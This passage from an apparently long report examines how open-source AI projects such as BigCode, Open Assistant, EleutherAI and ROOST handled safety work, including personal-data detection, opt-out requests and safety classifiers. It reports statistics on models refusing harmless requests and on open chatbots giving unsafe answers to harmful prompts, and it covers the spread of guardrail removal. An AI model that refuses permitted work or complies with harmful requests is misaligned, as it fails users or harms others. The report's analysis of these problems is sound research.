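The workers labelled 22,950 pieces of personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. BigCode had picked 7,100 of the files because existing tools had flagged possible sensitive data in them. It then used the labels to train StarPII, a small model that marks names, email addresses, keys, passwords and IP addresses so that software can replace them with placeholders.

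Two measures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal data, and recall is the share of the personal data that the detector finds. Li and colleagues report these results:

| Type of data | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 97.73% | 98.94% |
| Names | 86.45% | 97.38% |
| Keys | 62.38% | 80.81% |
| Keys, with the older tools | 3.62% | 49.15% |

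The test files contained 118 labelled keys. The detector's recall was 80.81%, so it found about 95 of them and missed about 23. Its precision was 62.38%, so it must have flagged about 152 items as keys, of which about 57 were not keys.

A false alarm replaces a harmless bit of code with a placeholder, whereas a missed key may let a stranger into somebody's account. The 23 missed keys were therefore a more serious problem for BigCode than the 57 false alarms. The older tools missed half the keys, and more than 96% of their alarms were false.

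In the governance card, Hughes and colleagues give the detector a single score of 90% that combines precision and recall. That score is fair for names but does not show the weaker result for keys, which was 70%.

The detector probably did somewhat worse on the full dataset, because keys are rarer there than in files that BigCode had picked for containing them. If they were ten times rarer and the detector raised as many false alarms, precision would fall from 62% to about 14%. Li and colleagues added some filters to reduce false alarms, such as ignoring very short keys. They also treated a name as personal data only if it contained a space, so a first name on its own stayed in. When the team rechecked 300 labelled files, the workers had missed about 9% of the keys, and the test can't count a key that nobody labelled.

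BigCode gave up on detecting usernames in code because the detector confused them with other parts of a program. In discussions from GitHub, it replaced each participant's username with a number but left in the usernames of people who were mentioned but didn't take part.

BigCode redacted personal data in StarCoder's training set but left it in The Stack itself, which other developers could download. Hugging Face did the same with version 3 of the dataset. It redacted personal data in the training set, but *The Stack v3*, its description of the full collection, warns that the collection's files may contain emails, passwords and keys, and that users have to remove them.

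### Is anyone still answering in 2026?

There's little sign that people at BigCode reply to individual requests. In its February 2026 tally, Ecosyste.ms listed no active maintainers for any of the project's repositories. Issues across the repositories averaged half a comment each, so at least 600 of the opt-out requests can't have had a reply at that point. Issues took an average of about two months to close, but that figure includes bug reports and all other issues, and leaves out requests that are still open.

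BigCode could carry out a request without replying to it, though, because it applied requests in batches when it prepared a new version, and nobody had to comment on the issue or close it. Lozhkov and colleagues reported removing code for 91 users and organisations, and arborelia's complaint confirms at least one later removal. Yet one participant in the *Opt-out form* discussion believed that even the earliest requests hadn't led to any removals. The tracker doesn't reliably show which requests BigCode carried out, even to the people who made them.

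The promise of an update every three months did not last. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report from August 2026, notes that The Stack had gone years without an update before version 3 came out that summer. Hugging Face's own code research team, not BigCode, built the new version. Hugging Face says it applied opt-out requests before the release and will do so before each later update, but it doesn't say how many requests it applied. It still sends people to "Am I in The Stack?" and again used StarPII to find personal data.

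### Forms or company staff?

BigCode's safety work lasted longer than most of Open Assistant's, possibly because BigCode made it a routine, with a form and people in charge. The form made it easy to ask for code to be removed, perhaps so easy that a small team couldn't answer everyone. But code left the dataset only when somebody built a new version, and those versions followed the companies' plans for models and data rather than the three-month schedule.

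This fits the simpler explanation that Hugging Face's employees kept the work going after the collaboration became inactive. Three of the five people credited with version 3 (Anton Lozhkov, Loubna Ben Allal and von Werra) had also worked on StarCoder2, so they already knew the process. A volunteer taking over the work would have needed someone to explain it and enough computing power to process more than 100 terabytes of code.

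Still, the routine saved the staff a lot of work because they had requests stored in a standard format and a detector they could run again. Lozhkov and colleagues used StarPII unchanged for StarCoder2, and the version 3 team used the same model more than two years later. Open Assistant left newcomers seven safety models to choose from, while BigCode had one detector with known error rates that a new team could use straight away. But neither team reports making the detector better at finding keys.

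The evidence for named owners is weakest. BigCode had named leaders, but it didn't identify anyone in its published documents as being in charge of the opt-out queue. Replying to people in that queue seems to be the part of the work that lapsed.

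## Why safety tasks were finished, duplicated or dropped

Hugging Face was still using BigCode's personal data detector three years after the project built it. Open Assistant's ethics test never reached its first question. Most of the other safety tasks in the five projects fell between these two outcomes.

| Task | Proposer | Owner | Result | Use | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message checking (Open Assistant) | Founders | Founders and moderators | Finished for over 10,000 conversations | In the published dataset | Ended with the project in 2023 |
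| Ethics test (Open Assistant) | sbmaruf | No clear owner | Dropped | None traced | None |
| Safety classifiers (Open Assistant) | Unknown | Two volunteers and Together, separately | Seven models, some probably duplicates, with no comparison | Unclear | No sign after 2023 |
| Removing personal data (BLOOM) | Unknown | Two working groups | Done for the web crawl only | In BLOOM's training | Unknown |
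| Tuned Lens (EleutherAI) | Ostrovsky, Biderman and nostalgebraist | Belrose, after the work stalled | Finished | Unknown outside EleutherAI | Code updated in November 2025 |
| Minetest sandbox (EleutherAI) | Huebner | Huebner | Software finished, alignment experiments dropped | One wood-chopping agent | No sign after July 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders (EleutherAI) | Cunningham | Cunningham's group | Finished | Anthropic and OpenAI used the method | EleutherAI's staff developed it further |
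| Removing illegal links (LAION-5B) | Outside researchers | LAION | 2,236 links removed | In the new version, but not in old copies | Unknown after August 2024 |
| Opt-out requests (BigCode) | Unknown | Nobody named | Code of 91 users and organisations left out of version 2.0 | In new versions of The Stack | Hugging Face's staff, after a long gap |
| Personal data detector (BigCode) | Unknown | BigCode | Finished, but weak on keys | In training data for StarCoder and later models | Reused without reported improvements |

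These ten tasks were chosen rather than randomly sampled, and all of them left enough of a public record to follow. Tasks that fail early usually leave less of a record, so these ten can't show how often volunteers finish safety work. They can still provide evidence against particular explanations. For example, a task that was dropped despite having a committed leader is evidence against blaming the failures on a lack of leaders.

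### Losing the people who know the code

The simplest explanation for dropped tasks is that volunteers leave. A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects by working out who had written most of the code. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects, and 315 projects (16%) had lost all their main developers at least once. Of those 315, 128 (41%) recovered by attracting new ones.

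Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects and got much worse results. About 90% had lost all their main developers at some point, and only 27% of those found a replacement. The results differ partly because Avelino and colleagues chose the most popular projects, while Nourry and colleagues accepted any with at least 20 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and ten contributors.

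The definitions probably matter too. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone only if somebody else was still changing the code a year or more after their last contribution, so a project where everyone stopped on the same day would not count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone as gone who had contributed nothing for a year.

The Open Assistant team closed the project about ten months after creating the repository. This was not unusual, as Nourry and colleagues found that projects were most likely to lose their main developers in the first year. Tools for testing AI models don't last especially long either. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools that test whether models still work when their input changes or someone tries to fool them. They counted a tool as inactive after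 180 days without a change. Only five were active in January 2026, and the median time to inactivity was 3.4 years.

Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* that 18,247 scientific projects tended to outlive comparable non-scientific ones. Projects lasted longer if other software depended on them or if people from government took part. Newer projects with academic participants had shorter lives.

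Losing volunteers explains the Tuned Lens well. The project stalled when Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy, and one new person revived it. In 86% of the recoveries that Avelino and colleagues found, a single new developer was enough. But losing volunteers doesn't explain why work on the Minetest sandbox apparently stopped, because Huebner was still writing for EleutherAI more than a year later.

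It may also be harder to find successors for safety work. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had rescued a project, and the most common reason, given by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. But when a filter removes someone's phone number from a dataset, that person never runs the filter and probably doesn't know it exists. The survey also suggests that offering to hand over a project isn't enough. The rescuers' most common obstacle was a lack of time, and some also struggled to get permission to change the code, usually because the old maintainers were gone.

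### Credit for models and credit for safeguards

In *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* (Interconnects, 2023), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that open-source developers were neglecting safety partly because the popular leaderboards ranked models by helpfulness. Making a model more capable improved its rank, but making it safer did not and might even lower it. Lambert suggested adding a measure of bias, fairness or alignment.

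Open Assistant's seven classifiers fit a version of this argument. Anyone who trained one could publish it under their own name, even though it was a safety model. A table comparing the seven models' error rates would have been more useful than an eighth model, but whoever made it would have received less credit.

The sparse autoencoder paper is an exception, because it was safety research and became one of EleutherAI's best-known results. Safeguards can be popular too. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that a classifier for sexual images was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, with 90.5 million downloads a month.

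Credit seems to depend more on whether work produces something with the contributor's name on it than on whether it is about safety. Community leaders told Ding and colleagues that members often wanted to turn their work into papers, blog posts, tools or presentations. Answering BigCode's opt-out requests produces none of these, and it is the part of BigCode's safety work that seems to have lapsed.

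### Owners, finish lines and values

No one was clearly in charge of Open Assistant's ethics test, and the participants never agreed on how many questions it needed, who would write them or what score would be good enough. This is a plausible reason it failed, but having someone in charge wouldn't have been enough by itself. The Minetest sandbox had a named lead, a deputy and a deadline for its early plans, and the alignment experiments still didn't happen. BigCode, in contrast, removed people's code on request without naming anyone to handle the requests.

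Whether somebody was waiting for the result is a better predictor in these cases. Open Assistant couldn't extend a conversation until volunteers had checked its first prompt. BigCode hired workers to label personal data because a delay would have held up everyone else. No release depended on the results of the sandbox experiments or a comparison of the seven classifiers. The sparse autoencoders are an exception: no release depended on them either, but that group was small and could finish a paper within a few months.

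Disagreement about values made Open-Assistant's ethics test harder to design, but there's no sign that anyone left because of it, so it explains less than it first appears to. Köpf's remark that people fight wars over their values was the fourth of about fourteen comments on *An Open Ethics evaluation dataset for Open-Assistant*. People kept making suggestions afterward, including a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Reddit forum about moral dilemmas.

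Volunteers on the same project also disagreed about what counted as rude or hateful, but they still finished checking the messages. The website combined their judgments instead of asking them to agree, which worked because each judgment concerned only one message. sbmaruf wanted experts to settle the categories before anybody judged an answer.

### Leaving safety to the next user

LAION labelled sexual images in LAION-5B and left it to users to remove them, and Nguyen and colleagues let each chatbot's operator choose which harms to block. Leaving these choices to others lets a project finish its part without deciding what everyone else may see.

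This explanation accounts better for why a finished safeguard may go unused than for why volunteers drop a task. The LAION-5B labels existed when the dataset was released, but developers could ignore them. The explanation doesn't fit the removal of personal data from BLOOM's web crawl, because BigScience made that decision itself, before training.

Some developers argue on principle that users should make these choices. Eric Hartford, who publishes models without built-in refusals, argues in *uncensored models* that software on a person's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster or a knife does. Cognitive Computations, the group Hartford founded, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values, a play on the US constitutional right to bear arms.

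Hartford's ownership argument is strongest when the user bears the risk, for example when an adult wants frank information about a legal drug. It is weaker when someone else could get hurt. Unlike a knife, a model could explain to a would-be poisoner how to do something they couldn't have worked out alone.

A commenter on Lambert's Interconnects essay asked, "Harmless against what?" The commenter saw very little overlap between their own idea of harmlessness and that of Ron DeSantis, the conservative governor of Florida. They also pointed out that companies hire people to read disturbing material so that models learn to avoid it, and that this work can traumatise the people doing it. Lambert had raised a similar problem in the essay, warning that AI companies were passing the burden of testing on to lower-paid workers.

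Lambert argued that models would do more harm as they became more capable, and that people would use a capable model whatever warning its makers attached. Lambert wanted the community to test models for dangerous or hurtful answers and publish the results as a scorecard instead of a ranking. Every developer can meet a fixed standard, whereas competition over a ranking never ends. The reader who had questioned the word "harmless" objected that anyone who disliked such a scheme would host their models elsewhere. This is a good objection to a compulsory scheme, but a scorecard would still help a small business that wanted a safer model and didn't know which to choose.

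Hartford's other main argument is that people who want to add their own safeguards need a model without any to build on. Lambert noted that Anthropic had also made its models helpful first and harmless afterwards, but doubted that the makers of uncensored models intended to do the same. The two sides agree that safeguards can be added later, but disagree about whether anyone will add them. Open Assistant's experience supports Lambert here, since its standard instructions for running the chatbot didn't start the safety service.

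The developers who reject refusals have since gained support. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing guardrails from open-weight models became much more accessible and popular within a few months.

### What tests of open models found

The first generation of open chatbots did badly on simple safety tests, though not all of them. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, gave 15 models 100 prompts that almost any assistant should refuse, on subjects such as suicide, fraud and child abuse. Three trained people judged each answer. These are some of the results when the models had no extra safety instructions:

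| Model | Access | Unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2.1 | Closed | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 1% |
| Command | Closed | 10% |
| Llama2 (13B) | Open | 0% |
| Falcon (40B) | Open | 1% |
| Mistral (7B) | Open | 49% |
| Open Assistant (12B) | Open | 60% |
| Dolly v2 (12B) | Open | 69% |

Open Assistant asked volunteers not to write prompts the assistant could only refuse, which probably helps explain its poor result. But the use of volunteers can't fully explain it, because Dolly v2, made by the company Databricks, did even worse. Openness can't either, since two open models did as well as the best closed ones.

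Vidgen and colleagues also tried telling the models to be careful and respectful. Unsafe answers fell from 25% to 16% on average, although Dolly's rose slightly. They tested the models without the classifiers that an operator might add, so the results don't show how often visitors to Open Assistant's website got unsafe answers.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test, which is what Hartford's side complains about. A more recent paper, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), reports how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was almost zero (−0.03). Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of the harmful ones. Airavata refused more of the harmless requests (41%) but also complied with more of the harmful ones (12%).

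Frequent refusal is therefore neither enough to make a model safe nor necessary for it to be fairly safe. But this comparison is between different models, and making any one model more cautious may still lead it to refuse more harmless requests.

Today's open-weight models refuse few ordinary requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the model's developers, compares Beam with two other open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real chats. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals were probably correct, because a few harmful prompts may have remained in the collection.

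In tests for *UniSAFE*, published in March 2026, none of the open models that also generate images showed any sign of a working safety filter, while the leading commercial models refused or blocked many unsafe requests.

### Money, expertise and the law

LAION-5B is the clearest case of volunteers lacking what a safety task required. They had no hashes of known abuse images and probably couldn't lawfully have looked at a match. The ethics test needed expertise, but no philosophers came forward when sbmaruf asked for them. BigCode needed labour, and Hugging Face paid $39,000 for it.

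But comparing Open Assistant's classifiers didn't require a lawyer or much money. A volunteer could have collected a few hundred labelled messages and run all seven models on them. Six of the models were small, so they needed little computing power. The Minetest sandbox didn't need much either.

Companies with plenty of money and experts drop safety work too. Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. OpenAI set up a team that July to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders had left. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* describes Meta's decision to stop using some automated systems for detecting harassment and misinformation as part of a wider retreat by online platforms. A company can order an employee to finish a task, and paying people solves the problem of volunteers drifting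 away, but its leaders can still change their minds and end a whole programme in a day.

### Did other tasks do any better?

If volunteers neglected safety in particular, their other tasks should have fared better. Around spring 2024, RepositoryStats, a site that tracks GitHub projects, counted 1,420 closed issues and 223 open ones for Open Assistant, so maintainers had closed 86%. By that measure, the ethics test seems to have fared worse than most tasks, but maintainers could close an issue without doing the work, and the total isn't broken down by subject.

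Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / LAION-AI/Open-Assistant issues and pull requests* lists 27 of the project's earliest issues, numbered from 51 to 99, and all but one were closed. However, the accounts of Köpf, fozziethebeat and "yk" (presumably Yannic Kilcher) had opened 22 of them. These people were running the project and could do the work themselves or find someone who would. sbmaruf's proposal depended on experts whom nobody had recruited yet.

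Tasks that nobody in charge was pushing are a fairer comparison, and they often stalled regardless of subject. One contributor's proposal to collect text from a Turkish website was still open after more than a year, with three comments. Issue 879, a request to turn on stricter checks in the website's code, was numbered four before the ethics test. In July 2026 Good First Issue still listed it as open, with two comments and no one assigned. A June 2023 request for a button to hide all chats was also open, although someone had been assigned to it.

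The ethics test drew about fourteen comments, roughly three times the average of 4.85 in Ecosyste.ms's partial tally. People were interested enough to discuss it, but writing the questions would have taken much longer than commenting.

In a second small comparison, this time of fairness tools, Mim and colleagues found only two projects with issue labels specifically about fairness or ethics. Issues about an ethics checklist were resolved faster than their project's average, while issues labelled "fairness" in a Microsoft toolkit took longer than average. With so few cases, there's no good evidence that safety tasks did worse than similar tasks in the same trackers. There may still be a difference, but finding it would require labelling hundreds of issues.

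### ROOST's shared tools

One attempted remedy is a permanent organisation that maintains safety tools anyone can use. The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Platformer put its initial funding at $27 million, from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. ROOST later gave a figure of $28.5 million, which included donated goods and services. Its founding partners also include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and several foundations.

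ROOST's own small staff maintains its two main programs. Moderators use Coop to review reports and decide what to do about them, and Osprey automatically applies a platform's safety rules in real time. ROOST built Coop on technology it bought from a start-up called Cove, with donors' money and free help from a law firm. It released version 1.0 in June 2026, and ROOST's *Coop 1.0* mentions security fixes and a public working group that meets every two weeks. Open Assistant's safety service seems to have lacked this kind of upkeep.

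ROOST also works with other organisations' models. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight safety classifier, after months of joint work with ROOST. An operator writes a policy, and the model judges whether a message breaks it and explains why. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST promises that nobody can ever withdraw the model. This is true of any model that people have downloaded, including Open Assistant's, but it doesn't mean that anyone will keep the model up to date.

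At the same time, ROOST started its Model Community, which is open to everyone. Its members mostly test and adapt safety models. An early description in ROOST's *model community* says that creating them is "not our primary purpose". This division of labour might prevent a repeat of Open Assistant's seven classifiers, because a company does the expensive training once and many people look for the model's mistakes.

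The community's first big event was a one-day hackathon in San Francisco in December 2025, with 75 participants from companies, universities and non-profits. One team tested how well the model worked with non-English policies, for use in humanitarian aid. Another built an assistant for people who handle appeals against moderators' decisions. A third checked whether the model approved of controversial statements when it had no policy to follow, which is close to what sbmaruf wanted to know about Open Assistant. OpenAI offered selected participants up to $50,000 in credits for its services. Chang and colleagues describe the participants as safety practitioners and other experts, so they weren't much like the thousands of strangers who wrote messages for Open Assistant.

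ROOST's repositories show growing interest but not yet much about who does the work. Between March and June 2026, Osprey's GitHub stars rose from 358 to 437 and its forks (copies people make to study or change the code) from 36 to 47. By June, Coop had 31 forks and the Model Community's repository had 15. In March, Osprey had 15 proposed changes waiting and 19 open issues, and ROOST had marked only one of those issues as needing help. That may mean the staff were handling the rest, but it also left newcomers very little to work on. These numbers don't show which platforms run the software or how many of the accepted changes came from volunteers.

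It's also too early to judge whether ROOST will last. The median robustness tool stayed active for more than three years, and ROOST is less than two years old. Its founding partners include companies that run large platforms, and if they lose interest it will need other donors.

### Who gets to decide?

Hugging Face, one of ROOST's founding members, wants communities to govern safety as well as use the tools. Its *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) argues that when only a few companies write the rules, their blind spots affect everyone, and users cannot see or correct the mistakes. It calls for open tests, shared definitions of harm, public lists of community-built safeguards, and governance that includes more than just companies.

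A public list of safeguards and a shared test would have helped the earlier volunteers. SummerSigh and shahules786 could have compared their models, and someone new could have improved the better one. Yacine Jernite, who co-organised the hackathon for Hugging Face, had helped chair BigScience's data governance group, so at least one person brought experience from the earlier projects.

The proposal is much less specific about how to settle disagreements. A community can share a list of harms and still argue about whether a joke belongs on it, and Hugging Face doesn't explain who would decide. gpt-oss-safeguard avoids the argument by letting each operator write its own policy. Nguyen and colleagues made the same choice for Open Assistant's safety data. Both approaches have the same weakness, because an operator who doesn't care about safety can write a permissive policy or not use the model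 at all.

Hugging Face also acknowledges that OpenAI openly released the tool but not the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. Outsiders can therefore adapt the classifier but can't check how OpenAI decides what to allow in ChatGPT. OpenAI commits on the model's page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, to using the community's feedback in future releases, but doesn't say what happens if the community wants a change that OpenAI doesn't.
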